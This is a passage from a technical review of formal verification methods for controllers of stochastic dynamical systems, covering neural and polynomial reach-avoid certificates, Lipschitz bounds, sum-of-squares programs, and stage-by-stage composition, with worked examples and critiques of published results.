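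Their algorithm finds such weights for a network of any depth by working back from the output. Each neuron's weight is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing connection strengths, each multiplied by the weight of the neuron it leads to. They prove that no other choice of weights gives a smaller product. With one output, the result is the same as replacing every connection strength with its absolute value, multiplying the matrices together and taking the largest entry. In the example, this gives 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 for x₁ and 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 for x₂.

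The remaining error arises because raising x₁ raises the first neuron and lowers the second, and the product of absolute values misses this cancellation. To remove some of the error, Badings and colleagues adapt an earlier result on averaged activation functions. A ReLU unit turns z into z/2 + |z|/2, which is half the identity and half a function with Lipschitz constant 1. For the identity half, the two layers merge into a single linear map, 2x₁ + x₂, so the opposing effects cancel before absolute values are taken, and the Lipschitz constant is 2. The other half keeps the bound of 6. The average of the two is 4, which is exact here. Without the weights, the same method gives (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

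A related improvement is to use separate constants for changes in the state and the action. A single constant L_f has to cover both, and in the pendulum it is 8.4 because the motor is so strong. The constant for the state alone is only 1.79. Replacing L_f(L_π + 1) with 1.79 + 8.4L_π more than halves K for a policy with a constant of 0.47. For the hand-built logRASM, using separate constants and V_low reduces the grid from about 110 million points to 13 million. Every version that Badings and colleagues tested, including the baseline, uses separate constants.

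They compared their Lipschitz bounds with those of LipBaB, a program whose bounds improve the longer it runs. Their method takes 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.0002 seconds after that. LipBaB's first bound took 0.5 seconds and was 40% larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to produce a better bound than theirs. For the pendulum certificates at 99.9999%, their method gave an average bound of 120, and LipBaB reached 81 within ten minutes. Both are well above 46, so either the trained certificates are steeper than they need to be or the bounds still overestimate their steepness. Waiting for LipBaB might not be worthwhile, because a typical run has three to ten rounds of verification and each takes only about 20 seconds.

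### Refining the grid only where it can help

Even with these improvements, most points in a uniform grid are unnecessary. The pendulum verifier of Badings and colleagues starts with a coarse mesh of 0.01, or about 20,000 cells, and subdivides only the cells that fail. Before subdividing, it checks for hard violations, which no finer mesh can remove, such as a value of 0.1 at an initial state. As soon as it finds one, it stops refining and returns all current violations to the learner.

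If there are only soft violations, the verifier estimates how fine each cell has to be. For the decrease condition, the main estimate is

suggested mesh = 0.8 × (V(y) − A(y)) / K.

The factor of 0.8 allows for nearby points where the fall is smaller. Suppose K is 690, which is roughly its value for the trained pendulum certificates at 99.9999%. At a mesh of 0.01 the margin is 6.9, so a point where A is 3 below V fails. The formula gives a new mesh of 0.0035, and the verifier splits the cell into nine, instead of the hundred that a fixed tenfold refinement would produce. If A is only 0.1 below V, the formula gives a mesh of about 0.0001, but the verifier refines by at most a factor of ten at a time, so it tries 0.001 first. This cap limits wasted work if one of the new points turns out to be a hard violation. Cells that have passed don't need to be checked again, because a finer mesh can't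 make them fail.

The learner keeps 30,000 counterexamples alongside 90,000 random states and replaces half of the counterexamples after each round. Its loss includes a margin for the verifier's expected mesh. A large margin makes training harder and verification faster, so the program starts with a fairly large one and cuts it by 20% per round.

Badings and colleagues dropped two terms from the 2022 loss function. They found that the Lipschitz penalty made no substantial difference alongside their other changes and can hamper training if its target value is too low. The term that favours certificates with their lowest point inside the target region made results worse at high probability thresholds.

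### What the experiments found

The evaluation uses the three tasks from 2022 and four new ones. In the hard layout of the 2D system, runs start further out, and two unsafe bars lie between the start and the target. The triple integrator adds a third state variable to the 2D system. The planar robot also has three state variables and steers around obstacles. The last task uses a drone with two position and two velocity variables.

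Each policy network and each certificate network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons, except in the drone task, where they have two. PPO trained the starting policies for 100,000 steps, which took under 30 seconds for the tasks with two state variables. All runs used a computer with a high-end graphics card. As described earlier, a result counts as a failure if three or more of ten seeds time out at 30 minutes.

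The table gives the highest threshold that each version reached, with the average run time at that threshold.

| Task | Both changes | Logarithm only | Lipschitz bounds only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 99.9999% (42 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9% (699 s) |
| 2D system, hard layout | 99.9999% (175 s) | 99% (668 s) | Failed at 80% | Failed at 80% |
| Inverted pendulum | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 90% (191 s) | 80% (721 s) |
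| Collision avoidance | 99.9999% (137 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99% (391 s) | 80% (252 s) |
| Triple integrator | 99.9999% (454 s) | 99.9999% (1,197 s) | 90% (1,208 s) | Failed at 90% |
| Planar robot | 99.99% (400 s) | Failed at 80% | Failed at 80% | Failed at 80% |

Most of the gain in threshold comes from the logarithm. With both changes, raising the threshold from 80% to 99.9999% increased the average run time from 77 to 137 seconds on the pendulum and from 69 to 137 on collision avoidance, while on the 2D system it fell slightly, from 47 to 42. With ordinary RASMs and the better Lipschitz bounds, the time on the 2D system rose from 45 seconds at 80% to 545 at 99.99%. The Lipschitz bounds mainly save time, except on the hard layout and the planar robot, where the logarithm alone wasn't enough.

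The baseline's failure on the pendulum at 90% is consistent with the 92.1% result from 2022. The 2022 run had three hours instead of 30 minutes, and it had to succeed only once instead of on eight out of ten seeds.

The minimum Lipschitz constant doesn't predict which tasks are hard. On the 2D system, the version with ordinary RASMs and better bounds reached 99.99%, where the certificate's constant must be at least 8,700. The same version failed on the pendulum at 95%, where the minimum is only 63. A likely reason is that the motor in the 2D system can move x₁ by 0.45 in one step, so the certificate can fall a long way in that step. The pendulum's angle can change by only about 0.035 per step without the velocity leaving the box. On the hard layout, the minimum for an ordinary RASM at 80% is only 10, yet both versions without the logarithm failed. The certificate there probably has to be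 high on the bars and low right beside them, where the runs pass.

A larger number of state variables remains a serious obstacle. The method failed on the planar robot at 99.9999% even with both changes. In preliminary tests on the drone, the full method reached 99.99% within 90 minutes on only five of the ten seeds, which would count as a failure by the standard of the table. Checking expected decrease with interval bounds alone would remove the Lipschitz constant from the check but require piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics. Badings and colleagues didn't test this idea.

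Badings and colleagues also tried starting policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, all at 99.9999% and without a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The pendulum results, described earlier, depended heavily on the learner's settings. The settings that worked for every pendulum policy failed on the hard layout and on collision avoidance for two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic and truncated quantile critics, after a million training steps. They conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the starting policy, but that settings that suit every task are hard to find.

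A threshold of 99.9999% can be proved only if the controller is that reliable. If even the best controller failed in one run out of a thousand, no certificate could prove more than 99.9%. In the 2D system and the pendulum, the noise is bounded and small, and the hand-built controllers never fail. The high thresholds therefore show how close the proven bound comes to the true probability, but they don't show that the method can precisely bound a real one-in-a-million risk.

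### Adjusted policies and altered systems

The paper's theorems apply to any fixed policy, but in the experiments the learner also adjusts the policy, at a tenth of the certificate's learning rate. No experiment kept the policy fixed, so the results don't show how many of the original policies the loop could have certified unchanged.

The final policies suggest that the adjustments matter. The Lipschitz bounds of the pendulum policies averaged 0.70 for those certified at 80% and 0.47 for those certified at 99.9999%, although the pre-training didn't depend on the threshold. The success rates in the table therefore might not hold for frozen policies.

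At such high thresholds, errors in the model also matter more. If one run in 10,000 meets a gust that the model leaves out and that topples the rod, the true success rate can't exceed 99.99%, whatever the certificate proves. The software is public, in *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025). *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) reuses 16 of its trained pairs of controllers and certificates, including two for the pendulum, and changes the dynamics while keeping the networks' weights fixed. In the pendulum runs, a random torque pushes the rod away from upright at three strengths. The original proofs don't cover these altered systems, so the paper monitors the certificate's value while the system runs.

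## Polynomial systems: certificates from convex optimisation

If a system's equations are polynomials and its regions are described by polynomial inequalities, a computer can find a polynomial certificate and the proof that it is valid together, by solving one convex optimisation problem. This avoids the repeated rounds of training needed to find a neural certificate, and the need to check each candidate at thousands or millions of grid points. In a convex problem, any mixture of two solutions is also a solution, so a solver can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, as neural network training can.

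### Stochastic barrier functions

Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced stochastic barrier functions in 2007 to prove safety in continuous time. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, they relied on Ville's inequality, which is the maximal inequality from the RASM proof under another name. In discrete time, a barrier function h for a safety threshold p satisfies four conditions:

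- h(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- h(x) ≤ 1 − p at every initial state.
- h(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- At every other state, the average of h after one step is at most h(x).

The system then stays out of the unsafe set forever with probability at least p.

This requirement can be too strict. For example, suppose a system follows x' = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Runs start within 0.5 of zero, the target is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and states more than 1 from zero are unsafe. Fewer than one run in a billion becomes unsafe before reaching the target. But Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a system that keeps running will eventually become unsafe with probability 1, and no barrier function can prove any positive p.

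One remedy is to bound the probability of failure over a finite horizon. Xue, Wang and Ong (2026), in *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems*, describe c-martingales, which allow the average of h to rise by up to c per step. The probability of failure within N steps is then at most h(x₀) + cN. In the example, the average of h(x) = x⁴ rises by at most 0.00036 per step, so the probability of failure within 100 steps is at most 9.9%.

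For reach-avoid, a better remedy is to stop imposing the condition once a run reaches the target. Call a state undecided if it is neither in the target nor unsafe. We need a function v that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 on the unsafe set. At every undecided state x, v(x) must be at most the average value of v after one step. If a run from x₀ reaches the target or the unsafe set with probability 1, the reach-avoid probability from x₀ is at least v(x₀). This is because v doesn't fall on average during the run, and its final value is at most 1 if the run reaches the target and at most 0 if it reaches the unsafe set first.

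In the example, v(x) = 1 − x⁴ proves that the reach-avoid probability is at least 93.75%. Runs end with probability 1 because each step from an undecided state has more than a 0.1% chance of landing in the target.

### From a nonnegative polynomial to a matrix

The condition at undecided states covers infinitely many values of x. The average of x'⁴ is 0.0625x⁴ + 0.015x² + 0.0003, so the condition for v = 1 − x⁴ is

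r(x) = 0.9375x⁴ − 0.015x² − 0.0003 ≥ 0 whenever 0.04 < x² ≤ 1.

A sum of squares of polynomials can't be negative, which suggests writing r(x) as s(x² − 0.04) + q(x), where s is a nonnegative number and q is a sum of squares. Outside the target, neither term can be negative. Subtracting the first term from r gives

q(x) = 0.9375x⁴ − (0.015 + s)x² + (0.04s − 0.0003).

To test whether q is a sum of squares, we arrange its coefficients in a matrix whose rows and columns stand for 1, x and x².

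| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04s − 0.0003 | 0 | c |
| **x** | 0 | −0.015 − s − 2c | 0 |
| **x²** | c | 0 | 0.9375 |

Multiplying each entry by its row and column labels and adding the results gives q(x) for any c, because x² arises both as 1 × x² and as x × x. q is a sum of squares exactly when some c makes the matrix positive semidefinite, which means that the same calculation gives a nonnegative result with any three numbers in place of 1, x and x². For this matrix, that requires the middle and top left entries to be nonnegative and 0.9375 × (0.04s − 0.0003) to be at least c².

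Finding s and c is a semidefinite program: a search for numbers that make a matrix positive semidefinite, where the entries depend linearly on the numbers. One solution is s = 0.06 and c = −0.0375, which gives

r(x) = 0.06(x² − 0.04) + 0.9375(x² − 0.04)² + 0.0006.

Anyone can confirm this identity by multiplying it out, and it proves the condition at every undecided state without a grid.

In practice, the coefficients of v are also unknown. They enter the matrices linearly, so the problem is still a semidefinite program, and the solver can maximise p as well. The multiplier s usually becomes a polynomial that must be a sum of squares. Higher degrees allow better bounds. In the example, v(x) = 1 − 0.01x⁴ − 0.99x⁸ is also valid and proves a bound above 99.5%.

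### What limits degree and dimension

For a polynomial of degree 20, the matrix has 66 rows with two state variables, 1,001 with four and 8,008 with six. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, estimate that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the matrix size. Going from two variables to four would then multiply it by about 3,500. Nonlinear dynamics enlarge the matrix further, since substituting quadratic equations into a certificate of degree 16 gives a condition of degree 32.

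The method also has limitations that more computing power can't remove. The sine in the pendulum's dynamics is not a polynomial, so someone has to replace it with polynomial bounds first. With two or more variables, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Solvers also work with rounded numbers, so a matrix they report as positive semidefinite may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. A rigorous proof needs a final check that accounts for this error.

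RASMs don't fit this scheme directly, because the region where V must decrease depends on V itself. Restricting the decrease condition to this region means multiplying V by an unknown multiplier, and this product of two unknowns makes the problem non-convex.

### How the conditions compare

Cao and colleagues compared several sets of conditions for the infinite horizon. The main ones differ as follows.

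| Certificate | Main requirement | Further assumption | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier and ranking pair | h does not rise on average, even in the target; a second function falls by ε at undecided states | None | Yes |
| RASM | V falls by ε where V ≤ 1/(1 − p) | The state never leaves the modelled region | No |
| Multiplicative RASM | V shrinks by a fixed percentage where it is below its unsafe level | The state never leaves the modelled region | No |
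| Plain value bound | v(x) ≤ average of v(x') | Every run ends | Yes |
| Discounted value bound | v(x) ≤ γ × average of v(x'), with γ < 1 | v is bounded on the safe states | Yes, for a fixed γ |
| Value bound with helper | v(x) ≤ average of v(x'), and v(x) ≤ average rise of a helper function | The helper is bounded | Yes |

The plain value bound, used in the example above, is valid only if every run ends. In a system that never moves, setting v to 1 at all undecided states satisfies the condition, which would wrongly imply that the system always reaches the target. With a discount, the condition becomes v(x) ≤ γv(x), which forces v to 0 or below. A helper function also forces v to 0 or below, because its value never rises when the system stands still.

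In general, because the helper is bounded, the sum of v over a run's undecided steps is limited on average. Runs that stay undecided for a very long time therefore can't contribute to the bound.

Several of these certificates can be converted into others:

- If h belongs to a barrier and ranking pair, 1 − h is a valid plain value bound. If the ranking function is bounded, it can also be turned into a helper.
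- Every RASM is a multiplicative RASM with suitable constants, and vice versa. The exponential of a logarithmic certificate is multiplicative too.
- If V is a RASM, 1 − (1 − p)V satisfies the discounted condition wherever it is nonnegative, for any γ of at least 1/(1 + (1 − p)ε). For the walk's 97.5% certificate, where ε is 0.2, a γ of about 0.995 is enough.

The last conversion means that a discounted condition imposed only where v is nonnegative can prove everything a RASM can. It has the same drawback, though, because the region where it is imposed depends on v, which makes the problem nonconvex.

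Cao and colleagues tested the conditions at a few thresholds on four systems with two state variables each. The table gives the highest tested threshold that each certificate met.

| System and method | Pair | RASM | Plain | Discounted | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, polynomials | Failed | – | – | 65% | 65% |
| Predator and prey, polynomials | 90% | – | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Linear system, networks with layers of 4 | Failed | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |
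| Linear system, networks with layers of 8 | Failed | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| System with a sine, networks | Failed | – | – | 60% | 60% |

A dash means they did not run the test, usually because they couldn't guarantee the assumption in the earlier table. The highest thresholds they tried were 65%, 90%, 80% and 60% for the four systems, so the table doesn't show the best bound each certificate could give. In the linear system, every run reaches the target within two steps, so the true probability is 100%. The failures there came from the small networks and the training. Polynomials of degree 4 proved 80% in under a second with all three value bounds.

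On the first two systems, the learner-verifier loop found no valid network within ten rounds, while semidefinite programming took at most 18 seconds per problem. Convex optimisation is therefore the better first choice for small polynomial systems. The comparison between certificates is weaker evidence, because the networks' results depend on training settings and Cao and colleagues report only one result per case.

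### Must a certificate exist?

A safe controller can lack a certificate of a particular form, as in the earlier example with bowl-shaped functions. The discounted value bound avoids this problem if v can be any function, because the discounted function described with that example meets every condition. For a single initial state, any threshold strictly below the true probability can therefore be proved by choosing a suitable γ. Xue published this result in 2024.

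A whole initial set needs one γ that works for all its states. Cao and colleagues called this an open question in December 2025. Xue and Ong answered it in 2026 for closed and bounded initial sets, but their certificate may be discontinuous. No polynomial can closely approximate a discontinuous function near a jump, so their result does not establish whether a semidefinite program will succeed.

Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proved in September that a continuous certificate also exists, under these assumptions:

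- The next state depends continuously on the present one.
- The safe set and the target are bounded and open (they exclude their edges). The initial set is closed and lies outside the target.
- One step from the safe set always ends in some bounded region, which rules out Gaussian noise.
- The noise spreads the next state in every direction, so that a region of tiny volume is always very unlikely to be hit.

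The proof approximates the discontinuous certificate from below with continuous functions. A good approximation differs substantially from the certificate only in a region of very small volume. The noise rarely takes the system there, so the two functions have nearly the same expected value after one step, and the difference fits within the margin between the true probability and the threshold.

The condition in the paper contains an extra constant β but is no more general than the discounted value bound, because replacing v by (v + b)/(1 + b), with b = β/(1 − γ), turns one into the other. The paper's advance is therefore the continuity of the certificate.

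A polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as needed. By Putinar's theorem, a polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region defined by polynomial inequalities can be written with sums of squares and multipliers, as r was above. One of the inequalities has to bound the distance from the origin, but it is always possible to add one that does. So if the dynamics are polynomial and the true probability is strictly above the threshold everywhere in the initial set, some semidefinite program will prove it.

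The pendulum used by Badings and colleagues has noise on both the angle and the velocity, as the fourth assumption requires. Omidi and colleagues used a pendulum with noise only on the velocity, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The final step can't be used for either pendulum because their dynamics contain a sine, which is not polynomial.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem doesn't bound the degree needed. If one keeps raising the degree and moving γ towards 1, the search will eventually succeed if the true probability exceeds the threshold by some margin. If the true probability is below the threshold, the search never ends, so one can't tell from a failure at degree 20 which case holds. To refute a threshold, one can reverse the inequalities in the helper conditions to get an upper bound on the reach-avoid probability, and search for one below the threshold.

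Xue's two tests show how the degree and γ affect the bound. In the first, a slowly drifting system has to cross most of a disc to reach its target, and the worst simulated success rate was 84.5%. With γ = 0.9999, degree 10 gave a bound of 80% and degree 16 gave 83%. With γ = 0.9, no degree up to 20 gave a bound of even 70%, and no higher degree could, because a run from the centre of the initial set needs at least eight steps, which limits the bound to 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the second test, the best bound rose from 40% at degree 14 to 55% at degree 18, while the simulated success rate was 58.2%.

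In both tests as printed, the program checks the certificate in a region around the safe set that is slightly too small. The region should contain every state reachable in one step, but in the first test it extends about 1.05 from the origin, and a run can jump to 1.105. The bounds are proved only if the certificate also meets its unsafe-set condition in the strip that the region leaves out.

### Certificates that change with time

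With a deadline, the probability of success also depends on how many steps are left. In the walk, position 1 has a value of 80% with one step left and 96.9% with five, and a single function of the position can't equal both. Mazouz and colleagues therefore use a separate polynomial R(x, k) for each number k of steps left. In its simplest form, their certificate satisfies four conditions:

- R(x, k) ≤ 1 on the target.
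- R(x, k) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set.
- R(x, 0) ≤ 0 at undecided states, where time has run out.
- R(x, k) ≤ the average of R(x', k − 1) at undecided states, for k of at least 1.

This is the backward recursion from dynamic programming with inequalities in place of equalities. By induction on k, R(x, k) never exceeds the probability of succeeding within k steps.

A polynomial can't jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target, as the exact R(x, 0) does. The full conditions therefore include slack terms, which allow small violations and are subtracted from the final bound. All the polynomials go into one semidefinite program.

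As a worked example, take their system

x₁' = 0.75x₁ + 0.15x₂ + w₁

x₂' = −0.15x₁ + 0.5x₂ + w₂,

with Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 in each coordinate. Runs start with x₁ between 1.6 and 1.7 and x₂ within 0.1 of zero. They have to bring x₁ within 0.2 of zero while keeping x₂ within 0.5 of zero. Without noise, a run from the centre of the initial set takes six steps, and x₂ swings out to −0.31 on the way. With three steps left, success from the start is very unlikely, so R(x, 3) can be low there and concentrate on states nearer the target. A single polynomial has to describe the whole route at once, which takes a higher degree.

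The paper gives these bounds for the infinite horizon, where finite-horizon bounds are also valid.

| Certificate | Degree | Reported bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single polynomial | 20 | 81% | 19 s |
| Single polynomial | 24 | 88% | 72 s |
| Time-varying, 10 steps | 10 | 91% | 28 s |
| Time-varying, 10 steps | 16 | 95% | 159 s |
| Time-varying, 20 steps | 10 | 95% | 89 s |
| Time-varying, 20 steps | 16 | 95% | 734 s |

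For the same degree, a horizon of H steps multiplies the worst-case amount of computation by (H + 1)³, which is 1,331 for ten steps. Using lower degrees can reduce computation by more than this factor, as the 91% bound shows.

However, the 95% bounds can't be right for the system as printed. From the corner of the initial set where x₁ = 1.7 and x₂ = −0.1, x₂ has a mean of −0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.11 after two steps. It is then below −0.5 in about 8% of runs, long before x₁ reaches the target, so the success probability from that corner is at most 92%. The experiment may have used different numbers, or the program may have covered only part of the unsafe set.

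A separate comparison over 50 steps uses published results for an earlier method with a single function. At degree 4, the earlier method proved 28% and the time-varying certificate proved 62%. At degree 8, they proved 37% and 78%, respectively.

Mazouz and colleagues also propose a single-polynomial certificate for finite horizons, but its conditions omit the requirement that applies when no steps are left. The infinite-horizon values of the walk satisfy these conditions without any slack, which would imply a 98.8% chance of success within one step, when the true chance is 80%. Adding the missing requirement would reduce the bound to zero. The paper's finite-horizon figures for single polynomials are therefore not proven bounds. For the infinite horizon, the same conditions amount to a plain value bound, which is valid if every run ends.

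The paper then searches for a controller and a certificate together. For a second version of the system above, it reports that a linear controller raised the simulated success rate from 19% to 95%, with a certified bound of 93%. But the constraint as printed only requires that, for every controller, the certificate's condition holds at some state, whereas a proof needs one controller for which it holds at every undecided state. It is safer to hold the controller returned by the search fixed and solve the verification program again.

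## Long tasks: certifying a controller stage by stage

A delivery robot may have to leave its dock, pass through two doorways and stop at a shelf, without hitting anything on the way. This can be treated as a single reach-avoid task, but then one certificate has to cover the whole route. In 2023, Žikelić, Lechner, Verma, Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed splitting such tasks into stages. Their method is called CLAPS (Compositional Learning for Probabilistic Specifications), and *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* describes it. It trains a separate policy and certificate for each stage and multiplies the proven probabilities. Five stages proven at 98% each give

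0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 90.4%.

To prove 99% for the whole task, each of the five stages would need about 99.8%.

### How the stages fit together

The multiplication is valid only if each stage's target lies within the next stage's initial set. The proof for stage two then covers every state in which stage two can start, so a run that completes stage one also completes stage two with probability at least 98%. The stages don't have to be independent of each other, but the noise must be independent from step to step. Otherwise, how a run reached a state could affect what happens next.

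If one stage's target set extends beyond the next stage's initial set, some runs arrive in states where no proof applies. These sets must also be defined over the whole state, not only position. A drone that reaches a doorway at full speed may be in the right place for the next stage but moving too fast for that stage's proof to apply.

A larger handover region is easier for the earlier stage to reach, but the later stage then has to succeed from more starting states, including worse ones.

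### From a task to a graph

The user of CLAPS writes the task in a small language called SpectRL, which has four constructions:

- reach a state where a given condition holds;
- complete a task while visiting only states where a condition holds;
- complete one task and then another;
- complete at least one of two tasks.

A program translates the task into a graph without loops. Each vertex is a region of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task from one region to the next. Each region is the target of the edges leading into its vertex and the initial set of the edges leading out, so completing one stage puts the system in the initial set of the next.

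CLAPS processes each vertex after all its predecessors. It keeps a proven lower bound on the probability of reaching each vertex, starting with 1 at the source. For every edge into a new vertex, it runs the learner-verifier loop of Žikelić and colleagues repeatedly, using binary search to find the highest threshold the loop can prove. It multiplies that threshold by the bound at the edge's starting vertex, and keeps the largest product across the incoming edges as the new vertex's bound.

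If the whole task needs 50% and the best bound at some vertex is 44.5%, no route through that vertex can qualify, because further stages can't raise the product. CLAPS therefore skips the edges leaving that vertex and trains nothing for them.

If the bound at the final vertex meets the threshold, CLAPS traces back the route that produced it. The resulting controller follows the first edge's policy until the run enters the first target, then switches to the second policy, and so on. It has to track its current stage because the same position can require different actions in different stages.

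### A tighter bound for each stage

Small improvements in the stage bounds matter more when there are many stages. The CLAPS paper therefore derives a better bound from a variant of the RASM that shrinks by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. A multiplicative RASM has three parameters: a factor γ between 0 and 1, a floor δ > 0 and an unsafe level λ > 1. Like an ordinary RASM, it is a continuous, nonnegative function V that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set. It differs in what it requires outside the target:

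- V(x) ≥ δ at every state.
- Wherever V(x) ≤ λ, the average of V after one step is at most γV(x).

An ordinary RASM that falls by ε per step meets these conditions with γ = 1 − ε/λ and δ = ε. Conversely, a multiplicative RASM falls by at least (1 − γ)δ per step. The existing loop can therefore train both kinds, and the old bound of 1 − 1/λ still holds.

The improvement comes from the time it takes to fail. Suppose no step moves the state by more than Δ, and V has Lipschitz constant L_V. V can then rise by at most L_V × Δ per step, so climbing from 1 to λ takes at least

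N = (λ − 1)/(L_V × Δ) steps, rounded down.

While V climbs, the condition on γ keeps pulling its average down. To use this, let Y equal V divided by γ^t at step t. V shrinks on average by the factor γ at each step, and the division cancels that shrinkage, so Y doesn't rise on average. Freeze Y at 0 if the run reaches the target first, or at its current value if V reaches λ first. Y starts at 1 or below. A run in which V reaches λ does so at step N or later, when Y is at least λ/γ^N. By the maximal inequality, the probability of this is at most γ^N/λ, which gives

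reach-avoid probability ≥ 1 − γ^N/λ.

(The proof in the paper's appendix freezes Y one step before V reaches λ and so misses the crossing. Freezing it at the crossing repairs the argument.)

For the walk on positions 0 to 4, the certificate with values 0, 1, 4, 13 and 40 proved a lower bound of 97.5% from position 1. The certificate's average value after one step is at most 0.862 times its current value, and the walker needs at least three steps to reach position 4. This raises the bound to 1 − 0.862³/40 = 98.4%, much closer to the true probability of 98.8%.

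For the navigation experiment described below, the paper compares the two bounds using γ = 0.99, L_V = 5 and Δ = 0.1. With λ = 10, N is 18 and the bound rises from 90% to 91.7%. The paper rounds N to 20 and reports 91.8%. Over five such stages, the product rises from 59.0% to 64.7%.

The paper's more striking comparison uses λ = 100, where the bound rises from 99% to almost 99.9%. These numbers can't occur together. The experiment takes place in a square of side 3, where a function with Lipschitz constant 5 can't rise by more than 30. Even in a larger space, γ = 0.99 would require V to fall by about 1 per step near the level of 100, but L_V × Δ limits the change per step to 0.5.

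The second problem is general. Near the unsafe level, V has to fall by about (1 − γ)λ per step, and it can't fall by more than L_V × Δ. So 1 − γ is at most L_V × Δ/λ, and N × (1 − γ) is below 1. If V can't change by more than 1 per step, as here, γ^N can't drop below 1/e, or about 0.37. The new bound then cuts the proven failure probability by a factor of at most 2.7. It would be exponentially tighter, as the paper claims, only if γ stayed fixed while λ grew.

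### The Nine Rooms experiment

The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a square building with three rows of three rooms, each one unit wide. The state is the agent's position, with both coordinates between 0 and 3. Each step moves the agent by up to about 0.1 along each axis, in a direction set by the action plus noise with a triangular distribution. The agent starts in a square 0.2 wide at the centre of the bottom left room and must reach a square of the same size at the centre of the top right room without touching the walls.

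The experimenters first treated this as one reach-avoid task. They trained a policy with PPO and ran the learner-verifier loop on it, but the loop timed out without proving any bound. The policy was unsafe, since some of its plotted runs hit a wall.

They then built a graph whose vertices are the centres of the nine rooms and ran the loop for up to four hours on each edge. The loop succeeded on nine edges. Rooms are numbered here by column and row, from (0,0) at the bottom left.

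| Proven bound | Stage |
|---|---|
| 75.1% | (0,0) to (1,0) |
| 74.5% | (2,1) to (2,2) |
| 73.3% | (1,1) to (1,2) |
| 72.3% | (0,0) to (0,1) |
| 72.2% | (0,1) to (1,1) |
| 71.4% | (1,0) to (2,0) |
| 68.5% | (1,2) to (2,1) |
| 61.5% | (0,1) to (2,1) |
| 57.7% | (0,0) to (2,0) |

The best complete route goes up one room, right two and up one. Its bound is 72.3% × 61.5% × 74.5%, which the paper reports as 33.0%. A five-stage route through (1,1) and (1,2) would give only 19.5%. Adding stages can lower the bound even when each stage is easier to certify. Going directly from (0,0) to (2,0) has a proven bound of 57.7%, and stopping at (1,0) on the way lowers it to 53.6%.

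The plan that looked simplest went through the bottom right room, but the loop couldn't verify it. The paper presents this as an example of why searching a whole graph is better than choosing the stages by hand.

With a bound of 33.0%, as many as two runs in three could still fail. The bound may also cover slightly less than the original task, because the paper describes each edge's unsafe set as containing only the walls next to the rooms that the edge crosses. A run that strayed into another room and hit a wall there would not violate that stage's specification. Including every wall in every stage would close this gap.

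### How far the product can be from the truth

The plotted runs of the three composed policies never hit a wall. The paper gives no simulated success rate, so the gap between the bound and the true success probability is unknown. The product can be lower than the true probability for several reasons.

Slack in the stage bounds accumulates. If five stages each succeed 99.9% of the time but the verifier can prove only 98% for each, the whole task succeeds 99.5% of the time, but the proven lower bound is 90.4%.

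Each stage's bound must also hold from its worst starting state, even if runs rarely reach that state. Suppose stage two succeeds 90% of the time from one corner of its initial set and 99% of the time from everywhere else, and only one in a hundred of the runs that reach stage two starts it in that corner. The product uses 90% for stage two, although 98.9% of the runs that reach the stage complete it successfully.

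Better stage certificates would directly improve the overall guarantee, because the composition uses only the proven probability for each stage. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) certified the stage from the middle room to its right-hand neighbour at 88% in a nine-room task of the same kind. Three stages at that level would give 68% overall. The logarithmic certificates of Badings and colleagues could also replace the ordinary ones in CLAPS without other changes to the method.

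### Tasks that never end

SpectRL can describe only tasks that finish. A patrol robot that has to keep returning to its station would need an endless chain of stages. With a 98% guarantee for each stage, the guarantee for the whole chain would fall to 13% after 100 stages and approach zero as the patrol continued.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-Regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) handles such tasks with one certificate for the entire run. Omega-regular properties are properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, such as "visit this region infinitely often", "eventually enter this region and stay there", and ordinary reach-avoid. The automaton reads which regions the system is in at each step and updates its state, much as the CLAPS controller keeps track of its stage. A run satisfies the property if the automaton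 passes through certain accepting states infinitely often. Some other states are rejecting, meaning that the automaton can never reach an accepting state from them.

The certificate consists of two functions of the system's state and the automaton's state, together with a region that contains every reachable pair.

The safety function starts at or below a negative number η and is at least 0 at rejecting states. Wherever it is at most 0, it must fall by at least ε on average in one step, and its possible changes in that step must lie within an interval of width M. The probability that it ever reaches 0 is then at most exp(8ηε/M²).

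The liveness function is never negative. While the safety function is below 0, the liveness function must fall by a fixed amount on average at non-accepting states and may rise by a limited amount at accepting states. It can't fall forever without rising again, so with probability 1 either the run keeps returning to accepting states or the safety function reaches 0. Together, the two functions prove that the property holds with probability at least 1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

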